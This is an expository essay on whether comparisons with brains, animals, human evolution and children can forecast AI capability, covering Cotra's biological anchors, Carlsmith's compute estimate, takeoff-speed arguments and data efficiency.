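People also often compare a model to a brain by counting its parts. If intelligence depends on the number of parts, a model with as many as a human brain should be about as intelligent as a human. Son made this kind of prediction when he compared transistors with neurons.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and language, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. These neurons connect at about 10¹⁵ synapses, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was therefore about twice the size of a human brain if we match parameters with neurons, but less than a five-thousandth of the size if we match them with synapses.

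A parameter is a single number in a calculation. It is more like a synapse than a neuron, which is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. Parameters and synapses both determine how strongly one unit affects another. But synapses keep changing as a person learns, while developers usually don't change a model's parameters after training. Some image-recognition programs also apply the same parameter at every position in a picture, whereas a brain would need many separate synapses to do this.

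Even among animals, where we can compare neurons with neurons, the total number is a poor guide to intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. An elephant's cortex is twice as large as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. Elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and at recognising themselves in a mirror.

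Counting only the neurons in the cortex puts humans back above elephants. This is a reasonable choice given what the cortex does, but it is easier to make when we already expect humans to rank first. It also fails for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that this whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number.

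Birds provide the best evidence that the number of neurons matters more than brain size. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, and more of them are in the forebrain. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains. This would help explain why ravens matched great apes in a wide range of tests, as reported in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Bird species with more neurons in the outer part of the forebrain also invent new behaviour more often. However, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that innovation also rises with brain size, so the number of neurons may not fully explain the difference.

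Differences in intelligence between people are even harder to explain by counting neurons. In each of three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the person with the most neurons in the cortex had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. Those counts come without IQ scores, but many studies have compared IQ with brain volume. Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 of them in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ.

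Comparisons with animals support only the modest rule that more units usually help when two systems are otherwise similar. Scaling laws already show this more precisely for AI models.

### How much arithmetic a brain does

Computation may be a better basis for comparison than parts, because we can ask how much arithmetic a machine would need to do the brain's work without assuming that the two are built alike. Joseph Carlsmith tried to answer this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

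Carlsmith's main method was to estimate what it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms. In the simplest version, about 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on a signal about once a second, and each signal takes about one operation to imitate, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second. He considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that programs can partly imitate, such as the retina, and worked out an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent.

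Carlsmith warns that this speed alone would not make a computer "equivalent" to a brain. The computer would also need enough memory and the right software, which might be very hard to create. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them, for about $100,000, matched Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, but nobody could make them do a person's job. If that estimate is roughly right, the missing part was the software, which developers now obtain by training.

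### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain to estimate how much computation *training* would take. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She called her comparisons with biology "anchors".

Cotra's main calculation starts with the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second. She multiplies this by ten, assuming that researchers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. A neural network that performs that many operations a second would typically have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, and scaling laws suggest that it would need about 10¹³ pieces of training data. The computation needed for each piece depends on what Cotra calls the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before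 anyone can tell whether it did well. If the horizon is H seconds, training takes about H × 10³⁰ operations. H might be one second for predicting text, or a billion seconds, about 32 years, for learning to do original science.

She also considered other ways of counting the computation that went into a human mind.

| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed to train (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
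| Lifetime | What one brain does by the age of 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, judged after at most 17 minutes | 10³² | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, judged after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, judged after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20 or 15% |
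| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's explanation of the report, which gives the short horizon a weight of 15 per cent and the long one 20 per cent. A summary by the researcher Rohin Shah reverses these two weights. Cotra assigned the last 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors are too low. After adding forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, she put the chance of transformative AI at about 8 per cent by 2030 and 47 per cent by 2050. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said her estimate of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

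We can already check the simplest version of the lifetime anchor. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Training GPT-4 took 8 to 40 times as many, and its effects did not match those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had expected this version to fail because by 2020 one game-playing program had already used a tenth of the brain's total, so she raised the estimate to 10²⁸ operations and gave it little weight.

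The evolution anchor has drawn the most ridicule. It assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that what nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces such an estimate gives us reason to doubt its others. It adds that averaging estimates removes random errors, but not errors that come from misunderstanding the subject.

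Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers a better defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but values the method as a way of setting limits. Repeating all of the evolution that produced human brains should be enough to produce something like them, however much of that process took place in worms. A limit of 10⁴¹ operations is very loose, but it gives us reason to think the necessary amount is finite.

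### How the forecast has fared

Cotra forecast spending and chip prices fairly well but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, or 5.1 orders of magnitude over five years instead of 2.8. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, which measured how much compute each needed to match a result from 2012. Later research found much faster gains on harder tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

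When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's updated version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already changed her own median to 2040. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

The data have refuted one input to Cotra's original forecast, and she deserves some credit for stating it clearly enough for other people to find the error. Alexander and his critic both conclude that the forecast itself was wrong, which is premature. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so we cannot know that 2050 was too late.

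Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, partly because he expected researchers to discover new methods that would make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. They changed the relationship between training computation and ability, on which Cotra's forecast relied, but they still run on the same kind of neural network as earlier models.

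Alexander also writes that AI "actually got 10.7x better every year". This figure is the growth of effective compute, so he is using the proportional rule for converting inputs into capability. Cotra's model does not need that rule, because it estimates when computation will pass a certain threshold without specifying how capability rises before then.

### From apes to people

A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Yudkowsky infers that a moderate change in a mind can have enormous effects. Evolution produced the differences between human and chimpanzee brains in several million years, a short time for evolution, mostly by enlarging and adjusting an existing design. If intelligence works like this, a small improvement to an AI system might suddenly make it far more powerful.

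The argument deserves attention because human evolution is our only example of a general-purpose intelligence appearing, and its effect on the rest of the planet was sudden. But if tripling the size of a mind were enough, we should already have seen the effect in AI. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is over four triplings, and this only moved it from preschool to elementary school on Aschenbrenner's ladder. The jump may come only at a certain threshold, which apes were close to and models have not reached, but the analogy gives no way of locating that threshold.

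Paul Christiano gives a different reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that chimpanzees were selected for survival and reproduction, and that being able to design tools or do science made little difference to either. Large improvements in those abilities could therefore have been easy for millions of years without evolution producing them. The abilities improved quickly once they began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce. Christiano argues that humans are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much smaller margin.

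AI developers, by contrast, want their models to be useful at every stage. If a small change would make a model far better at science, someone will probably find it early, while models are still weak, and the gains will arrive in many small steps. If this argument is right, the history of apes gives little reason to expect a sudden leap in AI.

The reply is strong, but it assumes that developers are good at finding easy improvements, and they overlooked at least one for a while. Before 2024, most did little to train language models to reason at length. When they started, progress on several measures became two to three times as fast. That change was much smaller, though, than the one from apes to people.

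### What culture adds

Much of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees may come from knowledge passed down over generations rather than from individual brains. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of malnutrition in a part of the Australian interior where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had adult human brains and had even started to eat a local plant, nardoo, but they did not prepare it properly. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it because earlier generations had worked out the method and taught it to them.

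Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea in 2007 by giving the same problems to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on problems that involved learning from others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since human adults would have done better at everything, but it suggests that social learning gives children their first advantage.

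A simple calculation shows how a small advantage in learning can have large effects. Suppose that each generation invents one unit of know-how and passes on a fixed share, s, of everything it knows. The total stops growing when the loss in each generation equals the one new unit, which happens at

know-how = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share passed on | Know-how in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
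| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

A species that passes on 99 per cent of its knowledge to the next generation instead of 90 is only a tenth better at teaching and learning, but it ends up with ten times as much know-how. The effect is larger if the species also becomes more inventive as it learns more. Human power could therefore have grown enormously without individual intelligence growing by nearly as large a factor.

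Developers train language models on a large part of what humans have written, so models already have much of the benefit of the culture that our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate. A slightly larger model can't gain that benefit a second time. But developers can copy a model exactly. If one copy learned something useful at work and the developer could add it to all the others, almost nothing would be lost between generations. Whether that would produce a jump depends on how well models can learn at work, which we can't infer from the history of apes.

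### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thinks the gap between an average person and Albert Einstein is much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, although people tend to imagine the two as about equal. He draws a scale on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, far above the chimpanzee. All humans have very similar brains, and evolution took much longer to get from mice to chimpanzees than to produce the differences among us. AI might therefore take decades to approach the human range and then pass through it almost at once. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander illustrates this with an AI that reaches an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

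Alexander found this convincing until he read data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually for most of their history.

He considers several explanations. Grace's is that harmful mutations make people differ in ability, just as breaking random parts makes some copies of a machine worse than others. We can learn little from the size of those differences about how hard it would be to improve the machine. Another is that brains evolved for other purposes and play chess very inefficiently, like a calculator built inside a video game because the computer will not run anything else. On this view, a bad player uses a tiny part of the brain's capacity and a good one uses much more. A third is that programs may seem to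 stay in the human range for a long time because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, as self-driving cars were in 2017.

Finally, Alexander suggests that the human range may be very wide. For support, he turns to the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5.

| | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
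|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 | 5 |
| Ratio | 5 | 3 |

The step from chimpanzees to humans is the larger one if we subtract, but the smaller one if we divide. Alexander admits he does not know which to use. The quotient has a true zero, but nobody has shown how it relates to intelligence, so we cannot use it to space the animals on Yudkowsky's scale.

Alexander also argues that the largest and smallest human brains in one sample, 1,500 and 1,050 cubic centimetres, differ by about as much as the smallest and a chimpanzee's. His figures do not quite support this, because the human brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains, at 275 to 500, are at least 550 smaller than the smallest human brain. Even an exact match would not mean much, because brain volume predicts so little of the variation in people's IQ.

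### Recent crossings

AI has crossed the human range much faster in recent years, at least on tests. According to *Situational Awareness*, GPT-3.5 scored well below the median person on many standardised exams, and GPT-4 scored near the top less than a year later. Image-recognition programs took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts. On the MATH benchmark, a doctoral student scored 40 per cent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. Models passed the student's score in 2022 and the medallist's in 2024.

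That is two years, compared with fifty for chess. But inputs now grow much faster, so comparing the two in years is misleading. During most of the fifty years, chips improved by at most 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, or 5 to 7.5 in total. At the rate of effective compute growth that Aschenbrenner estimates, two years add about 2. The chess crossing was therefore 25 times as long in years but only about 2.5 to 4 times as long in orders of magnitude. Counting better chess algorithms would raise that ratio, while counting the methods that improved MATH scores without more training would lower it. Still, much of the apparent acceleration comes from developers adding resources faster. The rough estimate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude also implies that close to two orders of magnitude would cover people within three standard deviations of the average.

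The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where we think the range begins and ends. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program was known to have beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Go programs therefore took 19 years to cross the range if we count from the 1997 game, or six months if we count from September 2015. On tests such as MATH, the 100 per cent limit also compresses the top of the range, because a gold medallist and the world's best mathematician might score almost the same.

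Yudkowsky and Grace can therefore both be right about different tasks. The width of the human range varies by task, so no single figure can predict how long AI will take to cross it. We can forecast the crossing for a particular task by measuring how much effective compute separated a beginner's score from an expert's on similar tasks. Forecasts for work without a reliable test, such as running a company, would still be guesses.

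### What children learn from

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. A child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the BabyLM challenge, a contest in training language models, limits entrants to that amount of training data. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

It is tempting to conclude that models are 100,000 times worse at learning. The comparison has several problems:

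- Developers use as much text as they can because it improves their models, and that amount may be far above what a model needs in order to learn a language. In 2023 the winning BabyLM entries, limited to 100 million words, did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions.
- Llama 3 learned about law, medicine and programming in several languages from its text. No 13-year-old knows that much.
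- Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask questions.
- Evolution has prepared children's brains for learning. This help has limits, since the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes of information for the whole body. It could contain a good method of learning, but not an encyclopaedia.

In Chollet's terms, the ratio of 110,000 covers only part of each learner's experience and leaves out what each learner knew at the start and how much skill it gained.

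The gap does show that much more efficient learning is possible, because brains already do it. This matters if developers run out of text. Aschenbrenner reports that repeating the same text helps for a while, but that the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. He compares current training to skimming a difficult mathematics textbook, and thinks models could learn more from the same pages by studying them as a person would. Children are evidence that learning from less data can work for learning to talk, but weaker evidence that it can work for becoming an expert, which also takes people years of reading and practice.

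Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving a model the same experience as a child. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to match words with objects, choosing the right picture out of four about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Children may learn words in some other way, but the result shows that a fairly general learning program can pick up some words from what a child sees and hears.

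### When an analogy can support a forecast

Engineers successfully reason from small things to large ones all the time. To find out how air will flow around a new aircraft, they can put a small copy in a wind tunnel. The same physical laws apply to the copy and the aircraft, so the two share a mechanism. There is also a formula for converting one into the other. At low speeds, the pattern of flow depends on the Reynolds number:

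Re = density × speed × length / viscosity

A half-size copy therefore needs air at twice the speed. The engineers can find out whether their prediction was wrong, because someone eventually builds the aircraft and measures its drag.

An analogy between AI and living minds needs three things to show how much capability a given increase in scale will bring: a mechanism that works similarly in both, a conversion that researchers have checked on known cases, and a prediction that could fail. Cotra's forecast had explicit conversions and made predictions, so people could identify what went wrong with it. But nobody has shown that training a neural network resembles a childhood or evolution closely enough for those conversions to hold. The argument from apes has no conversion, since it doesn't specify which change in a model corresponds to a brain three times as large.

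Language learning may be the best place to look for a sound analogy. Researchers could train models of several sizes on recordings of what children hear at different ages, and use the results to work out how a model's size and training data correspond to a child's age. They could then predict which sentences five-year-olds will misunderstand, and test those predictions with five-year-olds.
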